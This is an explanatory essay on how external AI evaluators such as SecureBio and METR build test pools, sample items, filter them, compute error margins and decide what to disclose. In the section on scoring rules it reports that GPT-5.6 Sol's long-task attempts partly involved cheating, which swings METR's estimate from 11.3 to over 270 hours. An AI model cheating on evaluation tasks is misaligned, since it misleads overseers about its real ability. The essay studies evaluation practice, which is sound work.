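# How external AI evaluators choose test inputs and what they should disclose

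## Who external evaluators are and what a test consists of

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI developer that test its systems and report what they find. Users, insurers and governments rely on these reports because developers don't disclose most details of how they build and test their systems. Evaluators can't test every possible input, since a chatbot, for example, accepts almost any text. They have to choose some questions, tasks or scenarios to represent the rest, and then decide how much to disclose about that choice.

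Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed 11% of its prompts. Readers can conclude little from that figure alone. If specialists wrote every prompt to provoke a failure, 11% may be a good result. If the evaluator drew the prompts from ordinary use, roughly one everyday request in nine goes wrong. If the developer had seen the prompts beforehand, the true failure rate could be much higher. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. Readers can interpret these figures because SecureBio reported the two kinds of prompt separately. A single pooled failure rate would have depended on the mix of prompts. Publishing every prompt would give readers more information, but it would also let developers prepare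 for the test.

The question became pressing in 2026 because outside testing became more important while evaluators still had little time to do it. After a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would expand their work with external evaluators, and on 29 September six companies signed a White House document promising the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more.

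### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in how they get access to a system, and in what they can afford to publish about the test.

Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test models on behalf of a state. According to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI belongs to an international network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators this year. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Like SecureBio, it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

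Scale AI, a commercial evaluator, runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on datasets the company does not publish. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues see a conflict of interest when one company builds a benchmark (a standard test used on many models), runs it and also sells access or consulting. They argue that such a company may shape the benchmark, perhaps only slightly, to suit its clients. Academic evaluators have more reason to show their work because they have less to sell. Stanford University's HELM project, for example, publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring.

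The law requires firms to submit to inspection by a statutory auditor, as when Deloitte audits a company's accounts. This role hardly exists yet for the most capable AI systems, although new state laws are starting to create it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. They write that developers currently grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator's report may therefore reflect the developer's choices as well as the evaluator's.

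### The parts of a test

SecureBio (2026) gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Each question is an item, or test input. An item can also be a task for an AI agent (a system that uses tools and works through many steps) or a whole simulated scenario. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network NAAIMES, calls one attempt at an item a trial. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run several trials; SecureBio ran at least ten.

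The pool is every item the evaluator has available, and the test set is the items it uses in one evaluation. An evaluator with 322 questions can use them all, in which case the pool and the test set are the same. An evaluator with 50,000 logged conversations has to draw a sample, and its result depends on how it selects the sample.

The construct is the ability, tendency or risk that a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a model's skill in virology directly. Correct answers to 322 questions are evidence of that skill, but only to the extent that the questions match the work of a real laboratory.

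The harness is the software, tools and settings through which the evaluator runs the system, and it can determine the outcome. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a long task in a harness that saves the task's state and retries failed steps, but never complete it in a simpler harness. Because the same model can score differently on the same items, even a complete list of prompts does not fully describe a test.

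Items also differ in who can see them. A public set is open to everyone. A semi-private set is unpublished, but the evaluator sends its items to outside systems during testing. A private set stays under the evaluator's sole control. The difference between semi-private and private sets matters more for AI than for school exams. Truong and colleagues observe that a pupil remembers a few questions at most. But an evaluator who reaches a model through an API (the interface by which other software sends it requests) must send the full text of each item, and the developer may log it. An evaluator that has never published its questions may therefore still have sent all of them to the company it is testing. OpenAI offers some testers an arrangement under which it retains none of their data, which lowers the risk but requires the evaluator to trust that OpenAI complies.

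### One evaluation from request to report

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its report makes it possible to follow the decisions in order.

The company and the evaluator agree on disclosure terms before any testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract terms treat even an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. The parties also agree on which version of the system the evaluator will see. OpenAI gave SecureBio two checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) and switched off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology requests. With the filter on, some test items would have measured the filter rather than the model's knowledge.

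SecureBio then chose what to measure and which items to use. NAAIMES advises evaluators to state why they are testing, then define the construct, and only then select tests, checking individual items by hand where they can. It also warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. SecureBio used four sets of knowledge questions, including the virology test and a set of 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge. It also used two sets of tasks for AI agents and a set of 542 prompts that experts had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. People had already chosen what to include in each set. The virology test, for example, leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so a high score gives little direct evidence about a model's knowledge of either.

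Three SecureBio scientists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models, choosing each question in light of the last answer, so there was no prepared set of questions for a reader to inspect. For this part, SecureBio reports the hours, the scientists' fields and their 36 combined years of laboratory experience, and readers have to judge the questions by the scientists' backgrounds.

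SecureBio tested only the later checkpoint on the knowledge questions. It ran the agent tasks in a harness built with Inspect, a widely used evaluation software package, and gave the models a programming language and tools specific to each task.

Test results can also depend on how evaluators count refusals. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, so whether it comes out ahead depends on whether the refused questions are counted. Excluding them changes the set of inputs after the run, and the choice is partly made by the model being tested. A model that refuses the hardest questions will look better on the rest. For one of its two agent benchmarks, SecureBio published results both with refusals scored as zero and with them excluded. For the other, it thought refusals left too few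 runs to support firm conclusions.

The report came last. Under SecureBio's published practices, the developer can see the report in advance and mark confidential business information for redaction, but has no right to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also redacts material that could help someone cause harm. In the GPT-5.5 report, for example, it quotes one of the model's answers with the dangerous objective blanked out. For the evaluations it keeps private, SecureBio does not share solutions or scoring information with the developer, and it reports performance as overall statistics so that a company cannot tune its model to particular tasks. It does not share a further group of tasks, the holdout set, with any outside party.

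OpenAI describes a wider power for itself than SecureBio does, saying that it approves publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers can learn from such a notice that someone other than the evaluator had a say in the text, but not whether the review changed anything.

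### Test content and test design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the items, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining marks into one score. The design is the construct, meaning what the benchmark is intended to measure, and the evidence that scores mean what the evaluator claims. The method for choosing items also belongs with the design, since the evaluator can describe it without publishing any questions.

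Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to have private content but a publicly documented design. Their example is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret and supervises the sittings, but it publishes detailed test specifications, its reasons for choosing what to measure, and studies of how well scores predict university grades across demographic groups. A university can still judge whether the test suits its purpose without seeing upcoming questions.

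Scoring rules are harder to place in the division than questions are. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range METR considers reliable, if they counted as successes. A reader who did not know the rule could not interpret either number. Readers can interpret a result without seeing the answer key, so it seems better to treat the broad scoring rule as something they need, even where an evaluator has good reason to hide the key.

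### Four audiences for disclosure

An evaluator can share different information with different audiences. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post that Canada's AI safety institute wrote for the international network, calls this selective disclosure and divides recipients into the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and developers. Other evaluators count as trusted actors under this division, but they want different information than governments do, so they are a fourth audience.

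To interpret a result, the public needs to know what kinds of items the evaluator used, where they came from, and what the score leaves out. Even developers often omit this information when they write about their own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with a published reporting standard and lists examples of test material among the requirements that all the reports covered less well.

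The tested developer may need the most detail, because it must reproduce a weakness to fix it. It is also best placed to train its next model on whatever it receives.

Regulators have to decide whether to rely on a result, and may need to see hazardous or commercially sensitive material that should not be public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

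Other evaluators want to repeat the work, so they need the test items or a close substitute, along with the harness, the settings and the exact version of the model. Each extra copy of the items increases the risk of a leak. Even government institutes have not settled how much evaluators should disclose to any of these audiences. UK AISI lists what to share and what to withhold as an open question in its account of one of the network's meetings.

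## How evaluators build a pool of test inputs

A careful evaluator starts with a decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. It turns that decision into a claim or threat to test, defines the construct it will measure, and lists the situations that matter. It does all this before collecting items, filtering them and checking what remains. Many evaluators skip the early steps and start from a benchmark already in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists existing practice among the main influences on evaluators' choices and warns that those choices may not match what decision-makers need to know.

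### From a decision to a construct

Suppose a government department is deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about welfare benefits. The evaluator needs a claim that a test could prove false, such as "the chatbot gives wrong advice about eligibility no more often than our telephone staff do". For this claim, the test questions have to be about eligibility, and someone has to find out how often the staff give wrong advice.

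When the decision is about danger, the evaluator starts from a threat instead. Some evaluators write the threat out as a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. A risk model helps them choose items because it identifies the step where an attacker would get stuck. If the hard part of a biological attack is laboratory technique, textbook questions are a poor measure of the danger. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the international network, NAAIMES, and people from industry left open whether evaluations should use risk models, since some tests only measure performance on public benchmarks.

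The next step is to define the construct. NAAIMES asks evaluators to write a working definition precise enough to test, state what it leaves out, and measure any component skills separately. The benefits chatbot has to know the rules, understand a muddled question and recognise when to pass someone to a human adviser. If the evaluator mixes inputs for all three skills in one pool, a chatbot that knows the rules but misreads questions could get the same score as one with the opposite fault, and the department would not know which problem its chatbot had.

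Some of the things evaluators want to measure are hard to define. NIST, the US standards institute, lists how evaluators should choose measurement targets as an open research question, and gives AI-driven productivity as an example. An evaluator could define productivity as hours saved, work finished or work that a customer accepts, and would need different test inputs for each definition.

The client's priorities also affect which items belong in the pool. NAAIMES gives the example of hiring software, where one firm may worry most about missing strong applicants and another about interviewing weak ones. An evaluator would want the first firm's pool to include plenty of good applicants with unusual careers, and the second firm's to include applicants who look convincing on paper but lack the skills.

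### The range of situations

A construct applies across many situations, and the evaluator has to decide which ones the pool will cover. For the benefits chatbot, the evaluator might list eight benefits, five kinds of claimant, three languages and four ways of asking, from a clearly worded question to an angry message based on a wrong assumption. That makes 480 combinations (8 × 5 × 3 × 4), so two items for each would make 960. Most evaluators don't have the resources for this and leave some combinations without items. With a written list, they and their readers can at least see where the gaps are.

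Evaluators can easily overlook language when they build a pool of test inputs. Members of the international network agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard may work differently depending on where people use the system. Ordinary users also misspell words, leave out facts and change their minds halfway through. An evaluator who writes clean prompts removes this variation, even though handling it may determine whether a public service chatbot works at all.

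The range also depends on whether the evaluator is testing a model or the product built on it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI through applications, while much of the research has focused on the underlying models. If the benefits chatbot looks up official guidance before it answers, the pool needs cases where that guidance is out of date or contradicts itself. Testing the model alone would not show how the product handles those cases.

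Readers can't tell how far a result extends unless the evaluator states the range of inputs it covers. In its research questions, NIST complains that people generalise some results beyond the test setting without justification. A score on 300 fixed questions describes only those 300. To treat it as an estimate for all questions about benefits, the evaluator has to define that full set and explain how the 300 relate to it, which depends partly on how they were sampled.

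### Where items come from

Evaluators have five main sources of items, and most pools combine several.

| Source | What it covers well | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | Hard or rare situations, with a dependable answer key | Problems the experts didn't think of, and the way ordinary people write | Specialists' time |
| Records of real use | Common requests in users' own words | Rare harms, and uses that people haven't tried yet | Permission, privacy protection and labelling |
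| Existing benchmarks | Comparison with earlier results | Whatever the original makers left out | Little money, but time to check the fit |
| Adversarial search by people | Failures that a determined user could cause | How often those failures happen in ordinary use | Skilled testers' hours |
| Model-generated items | Many variations on a known theme | Situations the generating model doesn't think of or understand | Checking, since writing is cheap |

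Records of real use are the only source that shows how common each kind of request is. External evaluators often can't get them, because the developer or the company running the application holds the logs. An unreleased model has no public logs, so the evaluator would have to rely on records from an older one. Those records reflect what people had learned to ask of the older model. If users stopped asking it for tax calculations because it did them badly, the logs would contain few tax questions, even if the new model's users will ask them often.

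In adversarial search, by contrast, a tester keeps trying prompts until something goes wrong, often in open-ended conversations like those SecureBio's scientists held. The evaluator can reuse the successful prompts on other models. But the tester found those prompts by testing one model, so they may be unfairly harder for that model than for its rivals.

When a model generates test questions, it can't reliably supply the right answers to those it can't solve. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by starting from a known answer. For example, they can take a working program, have a model insert a fault, and ask the system under test to find it. This method suits programming better than medicine or law, where inserting an error into an easy case isn't enough to make a hard one.

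An evaluator that borrows a benchmark inherits its makers' choices. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* compares well-known benchmarks by how their makers found the data, ensured its quality and measured performance, and by how each benchmark changed as models improved. An evaluator can examine any benchmark it is considering in the same way.

The choice of source also depends on who builds the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four arrangements: governments build evaluations themselves, work with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the work to AI companies. A company can draw on its own logs, while a grant-funded group may have to rely on experts and public benchmarks. If the evaluator records the source of every item, it can report results by source.

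### How filtering changes a pool

After collecting candidate inputs, evaluators remove duplicates, unclear questions, dangerous material and items they can't score. Each removal changes what the pool measures. For example, evaluators usually drop a question if two specialists disagree about the answer. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the cases that professionals find hardest.

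A common filter keeps only the items that current models fail. The filter is useful because a benchmark on which every strong model scores 98% can't separate them. But it also causes several distortions, which can be large.

An evaluator might start with 1,000 candidate questions, of which a model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. The model's true accuracy is 70%. The evaluator runs each question once and keeps the failures, which will be the 200 questions the model always gets wrong and about 100 of the uncertain ones. On a second run, the same model will get about 50 of these 300 questions right, or 17%. Because it scored zero on them the first time, it seems to have improved, although it hasn't changed. The new score also doesn't directly measure how often the model fails on the original pool, since it fails about 83% of the kept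 questions on the second run but 30% of the full pool.

Filtering also biases comparisons between models. A second model with the same 70% accuracy but different mistakes will do much better on the filtered pool, because the evaluator selected questions that the first model got wrong. Filtering with several models from different developers reduces this bias, but any later model that resembles them will still be at a disadvantage.

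This filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key, good models will "fail" nearly all of them, so the faulty share rises from 2% of the candidates to almost 7% of the 300 that remain. With a stronger model that fails only 100 questions, it could reach 20%. An evaluator who filters this way needs to check the remaining questions more carefully than the original ones, before release if possible, because faults found later are harder to deal with.

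Filtering for hard inputs matters little when the aim is to find weaknesses for a developer to fix, but it can seriously mislead readers who take the score as a rate of failure in ordinary use. An evaluator can serve both purposes by keeping a random sample of the unfiltered candidates alongside the hard set and reporting the two results separately.

### Checking that the items work

Validation checks whether the remaining items measure the construct. Specialists can read the items, and people with known levels of skill can attempt them. If experienced virologists do no better than students on a virology test, something is wrong with the questions. When software or another model marks the answers, NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

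Human results also help readers interpret a score. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim says it depends whether 90% on an evaluation is excellent or merely good. A comparison with people helps only if readers know who the people were and how long they had, because beating tired volunteers who had ten minutes each doesn't show that a model can beat a specialist who had an afternoon.

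### METR's time-horizon suite

METR's suite measures a demanding construct, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so every item needs a human completion time as well as a way to score it.

The largest source of tasks is HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 189 tasks in HCAST, in 78 families of related tasks, and reports that METR used 97 of them in its original suite of 170 tasks. METR also uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and some software actions that take a person seconds. For the 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total to 228. *Think Fast* (2026) describes some of the HCAST tasks METR has made public. In one, the agent builds a basic web server,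 and in another it breaks into a database through a flaw in how a website handles input. A program scores each task, usually as a pass or a fail.

#### How METR obtains human times

For HCAST, METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and records how long they take. If at least one person succeeds, the published time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For example, if two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. Leaving out failed attempts could make a task look shorter than it is, because people who gave up might have needed much longer.

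When nobody has completed a task, METR forecasts how long it would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, says these forecasts drew on information such as quality-check runs under looser conditions and how long people had taken on similar tasks. Because the forecasts could be far off, *Think Fast* treats the true time as anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5 times METR's published figure, so a task listed at 10 hours might take between 7 and 15. METR does not publish a range, so *Think Fast* uses its own.

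For RE-Bench, METR instead gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. It counted each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. The task length is therefore a time limit METR chose, and only the pass mark is based on people's results. Participants could use AI tools, which METR says may have raised their scores. If so, the pass mark is higher than it would have been had people worked without them, and models look slightly weaker than they should.

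#### Why the longest tasks matter most

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, METR estimates that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it has measured people's times on just five of those. Only five tasks in the whole suite are 16 hours or longer.

With five tasks, each one is worth 20 percentage points, so completing three instead of two moves a model from below the halfway line to above it. Running each task many times would measure the model's performance on those five more precisely, but they would still be only five examples of what 16 hours of work can involve. A model could do well because two of them happen to suit it.

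METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of all lengths and finding the length at which its chance of success falls to half. That length is within the range of the data when the model fails most of the long tasks, but beyond it when the model completes most of them, and the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This is one reason to distrust METR's higher estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, of more than 270 hours, since almost no task in the suite is anywhere near that long.

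Adding long tasks would help, but each one takes many hours of skilled work. Three people attempting a 16-hour task would need 48 hours in total, and some of them might fail. This helps explain why METR relies on forecasts where measurements would be most useful.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR rates each one on 16 factors that make work messy. The average task scores 3.2, and none scores above 8. METR says the tasks differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to well-specified software work, and doesn't mean that the model could take over an employee's next ten hours, which may include finding out what a colleague wants.

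### What official guidance says about choosing items

Most evaluators can't build a suite like METR's, and official guidance mainly helps them choose from existing tests. The NAAIMES best-practice document explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations. It recommends surveying public benchmarks first, many of which come ready to run in software packages such as Inspect and Moonshot. The evaluator then writes down what it expects each benchmark to measure and how that relates to the evaluator's objective. Evaluators of the most capable models should also check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for it to tell them apart.

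NAAIMES then distinguishes between benchmarks that measure the construct directly, those that are only related to it, and those that predict some later outcome. The distinction affects what evidence an evaluator needs. For a direct measure, the evaluator should ask whether the items cover the relevant tasks and resemble the intended use. For a related measure, such as written questions about practical laboratory work, the evaluator has to use threat models and specialist knowledge to argue that the measure is connected to the construct. NAAIMES also advises choosing varied items, so that a quirk shared by many questions doesn't drive the result, and checking whether the difficulty suits the purpose.

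A pool has to be larger than the test set if evaluators follow NAAIMES's recommendation to set some items aside for tuning. Evaluators usually tune prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they do this on the same items they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests trying things out on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the pool and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%. With a pool of 100 questions, the published score would be based on 20 to 30. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items set aside for tuning is what typically matters.

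The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's opening part covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NAAIMES takes three principles from the draft for deciding which items to include and how to run them: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Evaluators will often have to trade these off. For example, replacing last year's items with more realistic ones makes the results more useful but no longer comparable with last year's.

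Advice on building a test from scratch is newer. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, so evaluators don't yet have a final version.

According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should begin with light tests for signs of a problem worth pursuing, and state the limits of the work in their report. For the benefits chatbot, an evaluator with one week might try 50 questions on the most complicated benefit, because serious errors there would be enough to stop the launch.

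Starting with a quick test works well when the test finds a problem, but a test that finds none is harder to interpret, because there may be problems in situations the 50 questions didn't cover. INESIA's advice to state the test's limits matters most in that case, because a department in a hurry could easily take "we found no problem" to mean that there isn't one.

### How access to a developer's findings affects selection

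A developer usually knows more about its model's weaknesses than any outsider does. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe what information a developer could share and how an evaluator might use it. They argue that querying a model from outside can't efficiently cover its vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries. Information from the developer helps the evaluator decide which inputs to test.

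Information from the developer can help an evaluator choose test items. If the developer says how much hazardous material got past its training-data filters, and in which languages, the evaluator can write questions in the topics and languages where the model probably learned most. Details of the safety filters let the evaluator write prompts close to the point where a filter starts to block them. If the developer reports how much of the relevant range its own tests covered, the evaluator can test the rest. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was told not to answer.

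Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or adapt existing ones, and instead rely on available tools such as public benchmarks. They report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. An evaluator that learns on the first day where a model is weak can spend the rest of a short evaluation on those areas.

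#### Whether access lets the developer steer

A developer that gives evaluators access chooses what to share, so it can direct them towards problems it has already fixed and not mention the others. The evaluator then spends its few days confirming that the fixes work and publishes a reassuring report, even though nobody has lied. Charnock and colleagues themselves describe the information that evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A statement like that gives an evaluator some reassurance but doesn't help it decide what to test next.

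But refusing the information wouldn't make an evaluator independent. With little time and no guidance, it would probably use public benchmarks, which the developer knows well and may have prepared for. The developer would also still influence the test by controlling the evaluator's time and access. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit how evaluators use inside information, though not a strong one for refusing it.

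The most useful way to limit the developer's influence is to choose part of the test before seeing anything from the developer. NAAIMES considers it best practice to document and approve the planned experiments before work on the model begins. An evaluator could fix its core items this way before the developer's briefing, then add items afterwards but never remove any. The developer then can't steer the evaluator away from anything it had already planned to test. The developer can still use up the evaluator's time, so the evaluator also needs to reserve enough hours for the core items.

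Separate reporting also avoids penalizing developers for disclosing weaknesses. Suppose a model fails 2% of the core items and 30% of the items aimed at weaknesses its developer disclosed. A combined figure would make an open developer look worse than a secretive one and give every company a reason to share less. With separate figures, readers can compare models on the core items and treat the rest as a closer look at known problems.

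Complete records also give a developer less room to steer an evaluator than selected highlights do. Charnock and colleagues' fullest level of disclosure includes entire internal evaluation reports, with methods, thresholds and results, as well as transcripts of attempts to break the model. An evaluator with these can repeat some of the developer's tests, check whether the results match, and notice what the developer never tested. It still can't detect a report that the developer leaves out, unless it can learn independently which internal tests took place.

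## How many inputs to draw, and how

A pool usually holds more items than an evaluator has time to run, so the evaluator needs a rule for drawing a test set from it. In random sampling, the evaluator draws items at random from the whole pool. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into groups and draws a fixed number from each. In adaptive sampling, the evaluator chooses each new item based on the answers so far.

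### Random sampling and the margin of error

If every item in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, the share a model gets right in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share it would get right on the whole pool. If the developer can't predict which items will be drawn, it also can't prepare the model for those items in particular. The estimate will still be off by an amount that depends on which items happen to be drawn.

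In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh random questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true score. A repeat score would fall between 74% and 89% less often, roughly five times in six, because the new questions are also a random sample.

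The simplest formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items. For 83 out of 100 it gives 7.4 percentage points either way, or 76% to 90%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples and extreme scores, gives ISED's slightly lower range. Because n is under a square root, an evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the margin. The size of the pool hardly affects the margin, so 100 random questions measure a pool of a million almost as precisely as a pool of a thousand.

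ISED adds a second model that scores 87. The two intervals overlap, and the evaluator has little reason to think the second model is better. Comparing the models question by question gives a more sensitive test, but 100 questions may still be too few. Suppose the second model answered all of the first model's 83 correctly, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, the same model would get all four right one time in eight.

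The interval covers only the random variation from drawing a sample of inputs. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys, a poor harness, or a pool that leaves out important inputs.

### What a run of clean trials can rule out

Evaluators who test for dangerous behaviour often see no failures, and the formula above then wrongly gives a margin of zero. They can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

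If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. For 3,000 trials with no failures, it is 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. An evaluator who has one week to test a benefits chatbot and finds no errors in 50 questions can rule out only error rates above about 6%.

These bounds are loose for a product with many users. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. An evaluator would need three million trials without a failure to show that the model fails no more than about once a day.

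### Stratified sampling and reweighting

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured whether simulated classifiers treated two groups differently. One group made up about a fifth of the simulated population, so 41% of random four-query sets would have included no one from it. The researchers instead drew half of each query set from each group.

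Testing equal numbers of prompts from two groups works well for comparing the groups, but it distorts the overall failure rate. Suppose severe prompts, such as messages from people in a medical emergency, make up 5% of a chatbot's use. A random sample of 200 prompts would include about ten of them, too few to measure their failure rate reliably. The evaluator instead tests 100 severe prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The chatbot fails 20 of the severe prompts and 2 of the ordinary ones, a raw failure rate of 22 in 200, or 11%.

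To estimate how often the chatbot fails in use, the evaluator weights each group's failure rate by its share of use:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 1% + 1.9% = 2.9%

Both rates come from the same 200 answers, but the raw rate of 11% describes the test set, while the weighted rate of 2.9% describes expected use. If the evaluator had tested 400 ordinary prompts instead of 100, and the chatbot had again failed 2% of them, the raw rate would have dropped to 5.6% without any change in the chatbot. Readers therefore need to know the sampling rule to interpret a failure rate.

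Readers who have the failure rates for each group can apply their own weights. A helpline where 30% of messages are severe should expect a failure rate of about 7.4% from the same chatbot. The weights may be wrong, especially when an evaluator has to guess them without usage logs. If severe prompts make up 10% of ordinary use, the estimated failure rate rises from 2.9% to 3.8%.

The weighted rate of 2.9% is also less precise than it looks. Two failures in 100 ordinary prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%, and because ordinary prompts carry 95% of the weight, nearly all the uncertainty in the weighted rate comes from that estimate. An evaluator who mainly wants the overall rate should draw mostly ordinary prompts, while one who wants to know how the chatbot handles emergencies should draw mostly emergency prompts.

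### What a targeted search can show

Adaptive sampling is usually the quickest way to find failures. A skilled tester might send a model 500 prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, and get 40 harmful answers. Each of those 40 proves that the model can fail. But the 8% success rate depends on the tester as much as on the model, and a more inventive tester might have reached 30%.

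The tester picked those prompts because they seemed likely to work, and nobody knows how often real users would write anything similar. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated red teaming, in which software searches for the prompts. The search concentrates on prompts that make the model fail, so it can find where and how the model fails, but it can't give the probability of failure across a set of prompts defined independently of the search.

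The rule of three doesn't apply to 300 failed attacks, because the attempts weren't random draws from a defined set of prompts and may all have been variations on one ineffective approach.

An evaluator can still estimate how often a failure occurs by following the search with a random sample. If a tester finds that the benefits chatbot gives dangerous advice about sick pay, the evaluator can draw 300 sick-pay questions at random from real use and count the failures. Adaptive methods can also produce an estimate directly if the evaluator knows the probability of selecting each item and weights the results to correct for it, as with the severe prompts. This can work when software selects the items, since a person following a hunch can't supply those probabilities.

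### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas all assume that trials are independent. Suppose a test has 100 questions in 20 families of five, and a model that gets one question right tends to get the rest of that family right too. The test then gives less information than 100 independent questions would. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent questions is to divide the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around a score of 83% widens to between 67% and 92%. METR's HCAST tasks also come in families, so they need a similar adjustment.

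Evaluators also have to keep families of related items together when they tune on some items and report results on others. Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, with 6 to 12 conversations for each statement. They put all the conversations about a given statement in either the training set or the test set, so that their lie detector couldn't score well by memorizing statements.

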